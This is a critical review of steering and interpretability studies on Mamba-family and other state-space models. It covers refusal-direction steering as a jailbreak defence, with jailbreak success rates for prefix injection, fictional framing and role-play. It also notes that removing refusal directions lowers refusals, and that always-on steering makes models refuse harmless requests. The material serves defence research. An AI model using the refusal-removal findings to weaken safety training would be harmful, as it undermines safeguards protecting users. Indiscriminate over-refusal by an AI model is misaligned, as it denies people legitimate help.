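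They then combined the layer's activations across all tokens into one vector, weighting each token by an estimate of its influence on other tokens. They call the coordinates of this vector "activation subspaces", although each is a single channel. They labelled the channels whose values varied most across texts from the Pile, a large text collection, "delta-sensitive", where delta is the step size. Of the 768 channels, 668 received this label. But a channel can vary between texts for many reasons, and this selection does not show that the step size is one of them. Changing the step size and recording which channels respond would test this directly.

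Next, Mohan and colleagues set each selected channel to zero in turn and measured how often the model's most probable next token was correct:

| Effect of removing the channel | Channels | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls by more than 2% | 435 | 5 |
| Accuracy changes by 2% or less | 155 | 2 |
| Accuracy rises by more than 2% | 78 | 1 (unchanged) |

The factors come from a sweep on the Pile that scaled all 590 channels of the first two groups together. Accuracy was 47.0 per cent without steering, 47.4 with a factor of 2, 48.5 with a factor of 5 and 28.7 with a factor of 100. The best setting thus gained only 1.5 points on the data used to choose it. A factor of 1.5 lowered accuracy by four points, to 43.0 per cent, even though a factor of 2 raised it slightly, which suggests that the noise in the measurements is larger than the gain.

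### The reported gains

Mohan and colleagues kept these settings for all benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks are meant to test long contexts: RULER, which includes finding a planted fact in a long text (the "needle in a haystack"), Long Range Arena and LongBench v2. The scores, in per cent, also cover Stable-Mamba, a redesigned model that they trained from scratch:

| Task | Mamba-130M | Steered | Stable-Mamba | GPT-2 |
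|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, needle in a haystack | 84.0 | 92.0 | 90.0 | 94.0 |
| RULER, aggregation | 67.0 | 67.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| RULER, question answering | 66.7 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 58.0 |
| Long Range Arena, nested lists | 62.0 | 73.0 | 80.0 | 64.0 |
| Long Range Arena, retrieval | 61.0 | 61.0 | 60.0 | 20.0 |
| Long Range Arena, images | 25.0 | 35.5 | 37.0 | 66.2 |
| Long Range Arena, Pathfinder | 60.0 | 74.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
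| LongBench v2, accuracy | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| LongBench v2, confidence | 22.0 | 36.6 | 38.4 | 12.2 |

Steering raised the needle score by 8 points and the Pathfinder score by 14, and left the aggregation and retrieval scores unchanged. The time per test rose only slightly, from 0.709 to 0.713 seconds.

Some of these scores cannot measure what they normally would. LongBench v2 consists of hard four-option questions about long documents, and a model of this size could not answer all of them correctly. In Pathfinder, the model must decide whether a line connects two points in an image, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The same table gives Mamba-2 a score of 1 per cent and another Mamba model 4 per cent, which suggests a problem with the answer format or the scoring. The contexts were also at most 1,000 tokens long, which is short for tests of long-context ability.

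The needle result is more plausible but may be imprecise. If the test had 100 items and the errors were independent, the difference between 84 and 92 per cent would have a standard error of about 4.5 points.

### Two averages and two model counts

Mohan and colleagues also steered several models on six benchmarks: TriviaQA, SQuAD, MuSiQue, IFEval, RULER and DROP. They report an average gain of 23.32 per cent for Mamba-130M and 8.27 per cent across models, including some that had little room to improve. Assuming the 8.27 per cent average includes Mamba-130M and weights models equally, the others gained 4.5 per cent on average if there were five models in total, or 5.8 per cent if there were seven.

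Mohan and colleagues give a different explanation in their conference slides, where they report a gain of 8.27 per cent overall and about 23 per cent without "ceiling/floor cases". If the excluded cases showed no gain, they must have made up nearly two-thirds of the combinations of model and benchmark.

Mohan and colleagues also report that Mamba-130M's largest gain was 17.5 per cent, on IFEval, a test of following instructions. An average gain cannot exceed the largest gain, so if this figure and the average of 23.32 per cent are both right, they must use different units. A rise of 17.5 percentage points from IFEval's baseline of 72.5 would be a relative gain of 24 per cent, close to the stated average. Mohan and colleagues do not say whether they calculated the figures this way.

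The number of models also differs. The conference's abstract for *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* lists five state-space models and the abstract in the paper lists seven, with the same average of 8.27 per cent. The experimental section gives the number of models besides Mamba-130M as five but names six, one of which is "Steered Mamba", which is Mamba-130M with the intervention switched on. Counting every name gives seven, but only six are different models. One of the six is Hyena, which is built on long convolutions and has no step size for an activation to be sensitive to.

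Results for individual models appear only as bars in a chart, without values, so readers cannot recompute either average from the published tables. The slides also describe the gain as an increase in next-token accuracy, but IFEval normally measures whether a complete answer obeys its instructions, such as a limit on length. A gain in next-token accuracy does not necessarily mean that the models obey more instructions.

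### The controls

To check the choice of layer and channels, Mohan and colleagues steered other targets with equal strength and measured next-token accuracy on IFEval. Accuracy without steering was 72.5 per cent.

| Steered target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Delta-sensitive channels, layer 18 | 65.0% |
| Delta-sensitive channels, layer 19 | 69.0% |
| Delta-sensitive channels, layer 20 | 72.5% |
| Delta-sensitive channels, layer 21 | 59.0% |
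| Delta-sensitive channels, layer 22 | 61.0% |
| Random channels, layer 20 | 67.0% |
| High-variance channels, layer 20 | 33.5% |

Steering at layer 20 gave the highest accuracy in this test, but it exactly matched the accuracy without steering. This contradicts the reported gain of 17.5 per cent on the same benchmark. The controls may have used one factor for all channels instead of the mixture of 5 and 2, but Mohan and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

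The random control is also hard to interpret. Any two groups of 668 channels out of 768 share at least 568, so a random group of the same size would mostly overlap with the selected one. If the random group was much smaller, the comparison changed how many channels were chosen as well as which ones. Every score is a multiple of 0.5, so the test may have had only 200 items, in which case the 5.5-point gap between the selected and random channels would have a standard error of about 4.6 points.

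The experiments lack a simpler control, multiplying layer 20's whole output by 4, which would show whether the choice of channels contributes anything. If all channels of the mixer output had values of equal size, scaling 435 of them by 5 and 155 by 2 would make the output 3.9 times as long and turn it by about 27 degrees. Most of the intervention would therefore be a general amplification of the layer.

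### Whether layer 20 is a bottleneck

The procedure selects 87 per cent of the layer's channels and amplifies 77 per cent, which is too many for a bottleneck, a narrow part of the model that restricts the flow of information. These counts are uncertain because the published list of the channels whose removal does the most damage gives their number as 27 but contains 127. If all 127 are counted, the groups cover all 768 channels and the selection excludes none.

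The entropy measure does not clearly identify a bottleneck either. The slides state that low entropy marks a bottleneck, yet layer 20 has the highest entropy in the model. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 1.04 corresponds to 2.8 equally used components and 1.21 to 3.4, so layer 20 appears to use slightly more components than the layers before it. The slides do place the bottleneck at a similar depth in five Mamba models of 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, between 83 and 90 per cent of the way up. This makes it more likely that the pattern is real, but does not show that it limits performance.

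Surprisingly, removing layer 20 raised accuracy on the Pile from 63.5 to 77.0 per cent, while removing layer 19 lowered it to 33.0 and removing layer 21 lowered it to 32.0. Removing only the delta-sensitive channels of layer 20 raised accuracy to 78.0 per cent. Mohan and colleagues argue that layer 20 concentrates information too strongly, so either removing or amplifying its activations can help.

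This explanation conflicts with their sweep of factors. Scaling the channels by 0.1, which nearly removes them, lowered accuracy by 10 points, but removing them completely raised it by 14.5. The removed group included the 78 channels that the sweep did not scale, which could explain part of the difference. The two experiments also start from different accuracies on the Pile, 63.5 and 47.0 per cent, so they cannot have used the same test. If the higher figures are right, deleting the layer helps far more than steering it, which raised accuracy by 1.5 points.

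Mamba can adapt its time scale to the input because the formula for its step size adds a bias to a term computed from the current token. The slides attribute the bottleneck to this bias, and the paper wrongly adds that Mamba cannot adapt its time scale to the input.

The comparison with GPT-2 Small, a transformer with 124 million parameters, supports a weaker claim. Mohan and colleagues disturbed the selected activations in both models and measured perplexity on prompts with a missing fact, such as a country's capital. (Perplexity is lower when the model gives the right answer a higher probability.)

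| Relation | Mamba before | Mamba after | GPT-2 before | GPT-2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 40.2 | 231.1 | 121.3 | 79.1 |
| Original network of a programme | 44.6 | 220.4 | 77.1 | 74.4 |
| Diplomatic relation | 15.4 | 52.4 | 31.3 | 24.8 |
| Position in a team | 29.7 | 63.1 | 142.0 | 170.1 |
| Continent | 35.2 | 51.5 | 66.1 | 36.5 |

Mamba's perplexity rose for all nine relations tested, while GPT-2's fell for seven. The reported increase of 394.1 per cent for Mamba comes from a single relation, "original network". The mean of the nine increases is 198 per cent.

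The activations of layer 20 could be unusually important for facts in Mamba, but the whole model is also more easily disturbed than GPT-2. By another of their measures, small changes to the hidden states affected Mamba's output about four times as strongly as GPT-2's. Applying a random disturbance of equal size to each model would distinguish between these two explanations. The groups of activations also cannot match exactly, because GPT-2 has no step size.

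Stable-Mamba provides little further evidence of a bottleneck. Mohan and colleagues changed seven things at once, including parallel states with different time scales, additional gates and sparse attention, and did not test the changes separately. Any of these changes could have raised the scores, even without a bottleneck. They also state that the redesign adds only 256 parameters, but one of their tables lists about 1.8 million for the gates in each layer.

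### Better scores and control over behaviour

Even a well-supported gain in benchmark scores would not show that scaling can steer Mamba towards a chosen behaviour. Benchmarks count correct answers of many kinds, so an intervention that makes the model generally more accurate will raise scores on all of them. Steering requires making a chosen outcome more or less likely while leaving unrelated outputs mostly unchanged.

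Multiplication can provide this kind of control in transformers. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, trained a separate scaling number α for each layer and token position in GPT-2 models and replaced the activation h with

h' = h (1 + β·α)

The model should prefer one answer when β = 1 and another when β = −1. For the prompt "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:", the two answers are Berlin and Paris. With α = 0.5, for example, an activation of 2 becomes 3 for one value of β and 1 for the other. The training also penalised changes to the probabilities of other tokens and rewarded using few scaling numbers.

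On two synthetic tasks, scaling switched the answer and left other tokens alone as well as trained additive vectors did. For a 19-token prompt in GPT2-XL, it needed 912 trained parameters, while additive vectors at the same sites needed about 1.46 million. Stoehr and colleagues could switch the answer because they trained the factors for a particular pair of answers. Mohan and colleagues chose theirs for overall accuracy on the Pile, without a second direction or a test of a specific answer. Reducing their factor below 1 lowers accuracy but does not produce an opposite behaviour.

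*Mamba Modulation* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also uses scaling to improve Mamba's general performance, but targets a more specific problem, the model's decline on texts longer than those it was trained on. In a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2, the largest state norm measured on one dataset grew from 131 at about 1,000 tokens to 1,331 at about 8,000. Earlier methods rescaled the step size. *Mamba Modulation* instead rescales the matrix A, and reports that this works better in both Mamba and Mamba-2. For a state entry with A = −1 and a step size of 0.1, halving either number raises the share of old content that survives each token from about 90 to 95 per cent, but halving the step size also halves the weight the layer gives the new token when writing it to the state.

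General amplification of activations could strengthen unwanted behaviour along with useful skills. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that such interventions need further evaluation for fraud and bias, but their benchmarks don't measure either.

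## Steering refusal in Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and Zamba2

Steering barely affected refusal in the 2024 tests on Mamba, but in September 2026 Bosco and Srinivasan showed that it can have a strong effect. By steering with a refusal direction, they cut the success rate of one jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) on Falcon-Mamba from 98 to 5 per cent. This worked when they read the direction from the mixer output, but a direction from the residual stream broke the model's text. However, steering was no better a defence than a fixed refusal message, and on Falcon-Mamba it worked only for short answers.

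### The refusal direction

The method comes from work on transformers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran 13 chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the mean residual-stream activations for the harmless instructions from those for the harmful ones. When they added this difference at every token position in one layer, the models also refused harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list the physical benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga could be dangerous.

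Bosco and Srinivasan use the same difference of means, scaled to length 1:

u = (mean harmful activation − mean harmless activation) / length of this difference

y' = y + m·u

Here y is the mixer output and m is the multiplier, which is also the size of the change to y because u has length 1. The CAA refusal vector comes from comparing two answers to the same question. This vector comes from comparing two kinds of request, so it reflects any difference between them, such as topic and wording, as well as the model's tendency to refuse.

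The main test model is the instruction-tuned Falcon-Mamba 7B. Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues (2024), in *Falcon Mamba*, trained the base model on 5.8 trillion tokens. Bosco and Srinivasan also tested a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-6 and the hybrid Zamba2-7B, in which 13 of the 81 layers contain attention and the rest use Mamba-2. They compared these models with two transformers, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

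### Harm is readable in places that do not control refusal

Bosco and Srinivasan trained linear probes, classifiers that score an activation along one direction, to find out where Falcon-Mamba represents harm. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. AUROC was 0.95 at the step size Δ_t and 0.99 at the mixer output. Both were 1.00 on a less restricted set of prompts.

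The step size sets how strongly a Mamba layer writes each token to its state. When Bosco and Srinivasan replaced it with a constant, harmfulness could be read just as well from the mixer output, and the model refused 23 of 24 test prompts, up from 22. When they fixed the write term B_t instead, the model refused 20. These results suggest that refusal does not depend on the step size varying with the input, though a moderate effect could go unnoticed with only 24 prompts.

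This is because a Mamba layer computes the step size from its input x_t, which it also writes to its state. Any sign of harm in the step size must therefore already be in x_t. Suppose x_t is 3 for a harmful word and 1 for a harmless one, with step sizes of 0.3 and 0.1. If the layer multiplies x_t by the step size before writing it, it writes 0.9 and 0.1. With a constant step size of 0.2, it writes 0.6 and 0.2, which still differ. The input also reaches the output directly through the skip term D x_t.

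Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, found a similar gap in Mamba-2 heads whose step size is unusually large at boundary tokens such as newlines. Changing the step size in these heads changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing their output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The step size therefore helped identify important heads but was not the main way they affected the model.

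Even at a single site, the best direction for detecting a property may not be the best one for steering it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ v

where v is the difference of means and Σ describes how much activations vary within each class. With a small λ, the direction gives less weight to noisy coordinates. For example, if v = (2, 2) and the two coordinates have variances of 1 and 4, λ = 0 gives (2, 0.5). With a very large λ, w has almost the same direction as v.

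Across three models and two concepts, the best detectors accounted for the noise, while the best steering directions were closer to the plain difference of means. For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of v when both disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. In related work on hallucination, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that a dedicated direction detected invented content perfectly, but the direction that changed the behaviour had an AUC of only about 0.7. Bosco and Srinivasan likewise use a trained probe to detect harm and the difference of means to steer.

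### Aligning a transformer's activations with Mamba's

Two models use different coordinates, so a refusal direction from Llama has no meaning in Falcon-Mamba until one knows how the coordinates correspond. Bosco and Srinivasan ran both models on the same prompts and looked for the rotation R that brings the paired activations as close together as possible:

minimise Σ |R a_i − b_i|², subject to RᵀR = I

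where a_i is the transformer's activation for prompt i and b_i is Mamba's. Suppose two prompts give (3, 0) and (0, 1) in the transformer, and (0, 3) and (−1, 0) in Mamba. A quarter turn maps each activation onto its partner, and it also turns the transformer direction (1, 0) into the Mamba direction (0, 1). As *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) explains, this kind of map preserves distances and angles. It cannot stretch a faint difference into a large one.

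Before fitting the rotation, Bosco and Srinivasan rescaled every coordinate in both models to the same spread, which stretches the space. Without rescaling, the refusal direction carried over from Llama had a cosine of 0.68 with Falcon-Mamba's own, and the one from Mistral had a cosine of 0.35. With rescaling, the cosine was 0.998. A rotation therefore aligns the two spaces only after rescaling.

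A harm probe trained on a transformer worked almost perfectly in Falcon-Mamba after a rotation aligned the two models' activations. As a control, Bosco and Srinivasan fitted a new rotation to shuffled pairs, which matched the transformer's activation for one prompt with Mamba's activation for another, and the AUROC fell to 0.33. On RWKV-6, the AUROC was 1.00 with the correct pairs and 0.43 with shuffled ones, and on Zamba2 it was 1.00 and 0.52.

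In a harder test, they fitted the rotation and both probes on seven categories of prompts and tested them on an eighth. The transported probe and Falcon-Mamba's own probe both averaged 0.95 over the eight categories, and their scores had a correlation of 0.99 across categories. This correlation would also appear if the rotation had merely found Mamba's own refusal direction, because both probes score Mamba's activations and identical directions would do badly on exactly the same categories. Bosco and Srinivasan argue that the correlation rules out this explanation, because such a rotation would not reproduce the differences in difficulty between categories.

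The shuffled control is also weaker than it appears, because it mixes the harmful and harmless prompts used to fit the rotation. A rotation fitted on correct pairs could beat it just by aligning one model's harmful group with the other's. Shuffling only within each group would be more informative. If the probe still transferred, the harmful and harmless labels would be enough to fit the rotation, and the transfer would be little evidence of finer similarities between the models.

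Other studies keep the tested concept out of the fitting data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation on one set of concepts and steers with others. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps, which can stretch as well as rotate. Transported probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the target probe's advantage over chance, and transported steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent of the target vector's effect. One of the three models was from the hybrid Qwen3.5 family, so some of this transfer was also between architectures.

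Steering with a direction from another model also worked less well in Falcon-Mamba. Directions transferred from Llama and Mistral with a flexible linear map lowered the jailbreak's success rate from 97.0 per cent to 28.5 and 29.5 per cent respectively, while Falcon-Mamba's own direction lowered it to 5 per cent. The loss from transfer may be smaller for other concepts. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), steering vectors transferred by rotation scored 5.6 points lower for faithfulness than vectors computed in the target model.

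Borrowing a detector from another model is most useful when labelled prompts are scarce. With 64 labelled prompts and a new category of harm, a detector carried over from Llama caught 74.2 per cent of harmful prompts while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of harmless ones. A detector fitted in Falcon-Mamba on the same 64 prompts caught 62.8 per cent.

Removing a refusal direction makes Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and Zamba2 refuse less often, whether the direction comes from the model itself or from another architecture. The reduction is generally larger than that from removing a random direction.

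### Where to read the direction and where to add it

The residual stream is much longer, as a vector, than the output of any one mixer. In Falcon-Mamba its length is 13.8 at a layer where the mixer output has a length of 1.8, and in Mistral the figures are 22.0 and 0.79. A push that is large for the mixer output is therefore small for the residual stream, which makes it hard to compare the two sites fairly. Bosco and Srinivasan dealt with this by adding pushes of equal absolute length and varying only where they read the direction and where they added it. Each figure is the jailbreak's success rate on 100 prompts:

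| Direction read at | Push added at | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer output | Mixer output | 6% | 15% |
| Mixer output | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

A direction from the mixer output thus works at either site. On Falcon-Mamba, the first two rows have to agree because the two edits are arithmetically the same. In Mistral, only a push on the attention output passes through the layer's feed-forward part, so the agreement there is an empirical finding. It is less exact, with overlapping 95 per cent confidence intervals of 9 to 23 and 16 to 32 per cent.

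The 100 per cent in the last row overstates how often Falcon-Mamba complied with harmful requests, because the safety classifier counted repetitive nonsense as compliance. Steering with a residual-stream direction left only about a tenth of the model's answers to harmful prompts coherent, and it did not produce refusals.

Bosco and Srinivasan attribute this to the residual stream accumulating information, so that a difference of means taken there picks up many properties at once. They have some direct evidence from Mistral, where the refusal direction in the residual stream has a cosine of 0.74 with the direction that a role-play jailbreak adds. A refusal push of length 1 also moves the activation 0.74 along the role-play direction. At the attention output the cosine is −0.11, so the two directions are almost independent.

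A simpler explanation for part of the damage may be that the pushes add up across layers. The push is applied at eight layers of Falcon-Mamba, and the residual stream changes only gradually from one layer to the next, so its refusal directions probably point much the same way. Eight parallel pushes of length m add up to 8m, but eight perpendicular ones add up to only about 2.8m. If the mixer directions differ more between layers, equal pushes at each layer produce a much larger total push with the residual-stream directions than with the mixer directions. Repeating the comparison with a push at a single layer would remove this difference.

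Tests with weaker pushes suggest that the size of the push matters. With a push along a residual-stream direction of 5 per cent of the stream's norm, Llama's text stayed coherent and the jailbreak's success rate fell from 27.5 to 7.5 per cent. A 15 per cent push left no coherent text. On Falcon-Mamba, the 5 per cent push lowered the success rate only from 100 to 82.5 per cent, so the usable range there is narrow and the benefit small. Each test used 40 prompts.

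Two quite different refusal directions can also have the same effect. Cheng and colleagues compared refusal vectors from three methods in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. The vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another, but they shared about 90 per cent of the important connections through which they acted. A low cosine between a residual-stream direction and a mixer direction would therefore not show by itself that one of them is wrong.

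In RWKV-6, adding the refusal direction to the output of the time-mixing block (its mixer), at a quarter of that output's norm, lowered the jailbreak's success rate from 47.5 to 17.5 per cent. A random vector of the same norm raised it to 82.5 per cent with the text still coherent, so the site is sensitive to any disturbance, but only the refusal direction lowered the success rate. In the residual stream, adding the refusal direction at four times the stream's norm changed nothing, and Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the direction is inert there. But a vector that large should dominate the next layer's input whatever its direction, and it is hard to see how the text could stay coherent. Before accepting their conclusion, one should check that the edit reached the next layer.

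### Strengthening refusal when a detector fires

For the main defence, Bosco and Srinivasan combined the refusal direction with a detector. A linear probe reads the prompt once. If it classifies the prompt as harmful, the system adds the refusal direction at several layers for every token of the answer, and otherwise the model runs unchanged. They chose the multiplier separately for each model, keeping it low enough for the text to stay coherent. These are the success rates of prefix injection, the one jailbreak they tried on all five models:

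| Model | Where the direction is read and added | No defence | With detector and push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Mixer output | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Attention output | 98.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attention output | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| RWKV-6 | Time-mixing output | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Zamba2 | Attention output | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Zamba2 | Mamba output | 31.7% | 5.0% |

Falcon-Mamba responded at least as strongly as Mistral, which started from the same rate. The other rows are harder to compare because the models started from different rates and received different pushes. RWKV-6 was tested on only 40 prompts, so its 20-point improvement is uncertain. The standard error of that difference would be about 11 points if the two rates were independent.

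The safety classifier is reasonably accurate on coherent text. Two people rated a sample of answers without knowing which model or condition they came from, and the classifier's labels matched theirs on 94.8 per cent of the 97 Falcon-Mamba answers available for comparison. All five mismatches were safe answers labelled harmful, so the classifier tends to understate how well the defence works.

The effect varied a lot between jailbreaks. On Falcon-Mamba, the success rate fell from 87.0 to 16.5 per cent for fictional framing and from 81.5 to 30.0 per cent for role-play. Under role-play, the model often gave a disclaimer and then complied. On Mistral, the push reduced the success rate of fictional framing only from 96.5 to 81.5 per cent and raised that of role-play from 63.5 to 78.0 per cent. Adding a second push against the role-play direction helped on Falcon-Mamba, but not on RWKV-6 or Zamba2.

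Results also varied between models of the same kind. In Falcon3-Mamba, a second pure Mamba model, steering lowered the rate for fictional framing from 56.0 to 4.5 per cent. In a smaller Zamba2 with 2.7 billion parameters, steering the Mamba output lowered the rate for prefix injection only from 98.3 to 81.7 per cent.

No strength of steering made Codestral-Mamba, a Mamba-2 model for writing code, refuse before its text became incoherent, even though a probe detected harmful prompts perfectly. Bosco and Srinivasan point out that this model rarely refuses anything, so there is little refusal to strengthen. This may also be why the refusal vector had so little effect in the 2024 tests on Mamba.

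### Refusing harmless requests

The steering push does not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. When Bosco and Srinivasan applied it to every prompt, Falcon-Mamba refused 86 per cent of harmless requests that merely sound risky. With the detector, it refused 12 per cent, the same as without steering. Always-on steering also produced refusal rates of 87 per cent on Llama, 69 per cent on Mistral and 99 per cent at Zamba2's attention output. It therefore reduces jailbreaks largely by making the model refuse indiscriminately. *PatchBench* (2026) uses always-on refusal steering as a control for the same reason, and reports that it noticeably worsens answers to harmless prompts.

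The unchanged 12 per cent is weak evidence that the detector is selective, because Bosco and Srinivasan trained it not to fire on prompts of this kind. On OR-Bench-hard, a set of harmless requests that models often refuse, the detector wrongly fired on 21 per cent of prompts, and Falcon-Mamba's refusal rate rose from 32.5 to 46.3 per cent.

A simpler defence skips the steering and returns a fixed refusal message whenever the detector that triggers steering fires. Both methods reduced the jailbreak's success to zero in this comparison, and the simpler one refused 47.5 per cent of OR-Bench-hard prompts, about the same as steering. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore present their method as evidence about where models represent refusal, and do not claim that it is a better defence.

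The detector can also respond to the wrong feature. Detectors trained only on plain prompts fired on every harmless request inside a jailbreak template in Mistral, Llama and Zamba2, and on 78 per cent of them in Falcon-Mamba. Adding such requests to the training data solved the problem everywhere except at Zamba2's Mamba output, where the detector still fired on all of them. The 5 per cent result at that site therefore has no usable detector to go with it. In RWKV-6, by contrast, the detector completely missed one published jailbreak.

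Falcon-Mamba's MMLU score stayed at 47.8 per cent with the defence installed. The detector never triggered on the MMLU questions, so the defence never steered the model's answers, and the unchanged score does not measure the side effects of steering.

### Longer answers and the recurrent state

All the defence results above come from answers of at most 64 tokens. Bosco and Srinivasan repeated the Falcon-Mamba test with 256 tokens and 200 prompts for each setting:

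| Multiplier | Success of prefix injection | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no push) | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 17.5% | 10.5% |
| 6 | 48.5% | 0.0% |

The multiplier of 4 that worked for short answers left only a tenth of the longer answers coherent, and smaller multipliers had no effect on the jailbreak. No multiplier reliably produced a coherent refusal. This seriously limits the main result, since many ordinary answers are longer than 64 tokens.

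The recurrent state may contribute to the breakdown, since repeated steering accumulates in the states of the layers above. With a decay factor of 0.99, this accumulated effect almost doubles between 64 and 256 tokens, from 47 to 92 per cent of its final level. But repetitive text also makes further repetition more likely in any language model. Running the same length test on Mistral and Llama would help separate the two possible causes.

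Bosco and Srinivasan edit the mixer output, which the layer computes after it has read from its state. The edit changes the inputs to later layers, and through them those layers' states, but not what the edited layer has stored. They also steered Falcon-Mamba through the skip term D x_t alone, which carries nothing from the state. With steering always on, this lowered the jailbreak's success rate from 100 to 17.5 per cent but raised refusals of harmless requests from 13.3 to 43.3 per cent.

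Steering the mixer's input instead changes the same layer's state, step size, and write and readout terms. This gave the worst trade-off. The strongest steering that kept the text coherent lowered the jailbreak's success only to 57.5 per cent, and the model then refused every harmless request in the test. Because steering the input changes more than the state, the result does not show how refusal would respond to editing the stored state alone, as Wang and Reid did with individual words.

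## Writing a chosen concept into the state of Mamba and Nemotron models

Wang and Reid edited the stored state directly to replace one concept with another, such as Canada with Brazil. With their most effective edit, the models nearly always ranked the new concept's name among their five most likely next tokens. But the models rarely used the new concept to answer a further question, such as which language people speak in Brazil.

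The recurrent models were Mamba-1 2.8B, Mamba-2 2.7B, Mamba-3 1.5B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Pythia 2.8B, a transformer, was a control.

### The Jacobian lens

CAA finds a direction by comparing examples. The Jacobian lens, which supplies the directions for these edits, instead measures how a small change to an activation alters what the model is likely to output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it for Anthropic's Claude models. For a layer l it is the average derivative

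J_l = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_l

where h_l is the residual stream at one token position and h_final is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. If the model scores a word by comparing h_final with a vector w, the direction in layer l that raises the word's score most, on average, is

J_lᵀ w

Suppose J_l has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and the vector for "Brazil" is w = (1, 0). The Brazil direction in layer l is then (1, 2). Moving the activation by (0.1, 0.2) changes the final residual stream by (0.5, 0.2) and raises Brazil's score by 0.5. Moving it the same distance at right angles, by (0.2, −0.1), does not change the score.

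Averaging over texts separates a general tendency to output a word from the role the activation plays in one text. If a change raises Brazil's score by 3 in one text, raises it by 1 in another and lowers it by 1 in a third, the average effect is 1. Effects that differ in sign between texts largely cancel. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) also mentions a statistical interpretation. By Stein's lemma, if the activations are normally distributed, the average derivative equals the slope of the best linear prediction of the output. For example, if the output is x² and x is normal with a mean of 3, the derivative 2x averages 6, and the slope is also 6. Real activations are not exactly normal, so the match is approximate.

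Gurnee and colleagues also compared these directions with ordinary concept vectors, computed from mean activations much as in CAA. A combination of 16 word directions accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of a typical concept vector's variance. When they used this part of the vector to swap one concept for another, the new word entered Claude's top five on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they used the remaining part, rescaled to the same size. Much of a difference-of-means vector may therefore have little effect on which word the model names.

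An average derivative can still be a poor match for the derivatives of individual texts. Wang and Reid computed the derivative for Mamba-2's residual stream at one position in each of 200 texts. The mean cosine between derivatives from two texts was 0.03 at the first layer, 0.16 halfway through the model, and 0.54 at layer 56 of 64. In the lower layers, a direction that raises a word's score on average may have a different effect in a particular prompt.

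For the recurrent state, they take the derivative with respect to s_t instead of h_l. A state entry can affect the output through the layer's readout at the current token or through the next state, so they work backwards through the text:

g_t = r_t + g_(t+1) A_(t+1)

Here r_t is the effect through the current readout, A_(t+1) is the next decay factor, and g_t is the total effect. The full state lens averages g_t, which gives more weight to entries that decay more slowly, while a readout-only version averages r_t. If two entries have equal readout effects but decay factors of 0.99 and 0.9, the full lens weights them roughly 100 to 10 in a long text, while the readout-only lens weights them equally.

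Both versions convert a state into scores for the whole vocabulary, so researchers can use them to read words from the state and to find directions for editing it. Fitting them requires only the frozen model's derivatives on 1,000 encyclopedia passages, not concept labels.

### Readable words in the state

Wang and Reid first tested whether the lens could find concepts that a model needs but never outputs. In one prompt, Mamba-2 must name the country north of the US state that contains the Space Needle. The prompt never mentions Seattle, but the lens finds it on the way to the answer, Canada. They scored the lens from 0 to 1 by how highly it ranked such intermediate concepts in its best layer. These are the scores for Mamba-2:

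| Task | Residual stream | State | Both combined | State with shuffled coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step facts | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

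The state scored better than the residual stream on all six tasks, although both did badly on poetry. On Mamba-1 and Mamba-3, the state scored better on five of the six. Those counts are based on whichever state lens did better on each task, which gives the state a slight advantage.

In the Space Needle prompt, Seattle ranks first in the layer 28 state from the end of "Needle" to the last token. In the residual stream, Seattle drops out of the top 100 at every layer while the model reads "its northern border", then returns at the end. But when the prompt asks which month has emerald as its birthstone, the answer, May, never enters the state lens's top 100. It appears in the residual stream near the end, and the model answers correctly. Wang and Reid selected both prompts as illustrations, so these examples do not show which pattern is typical.

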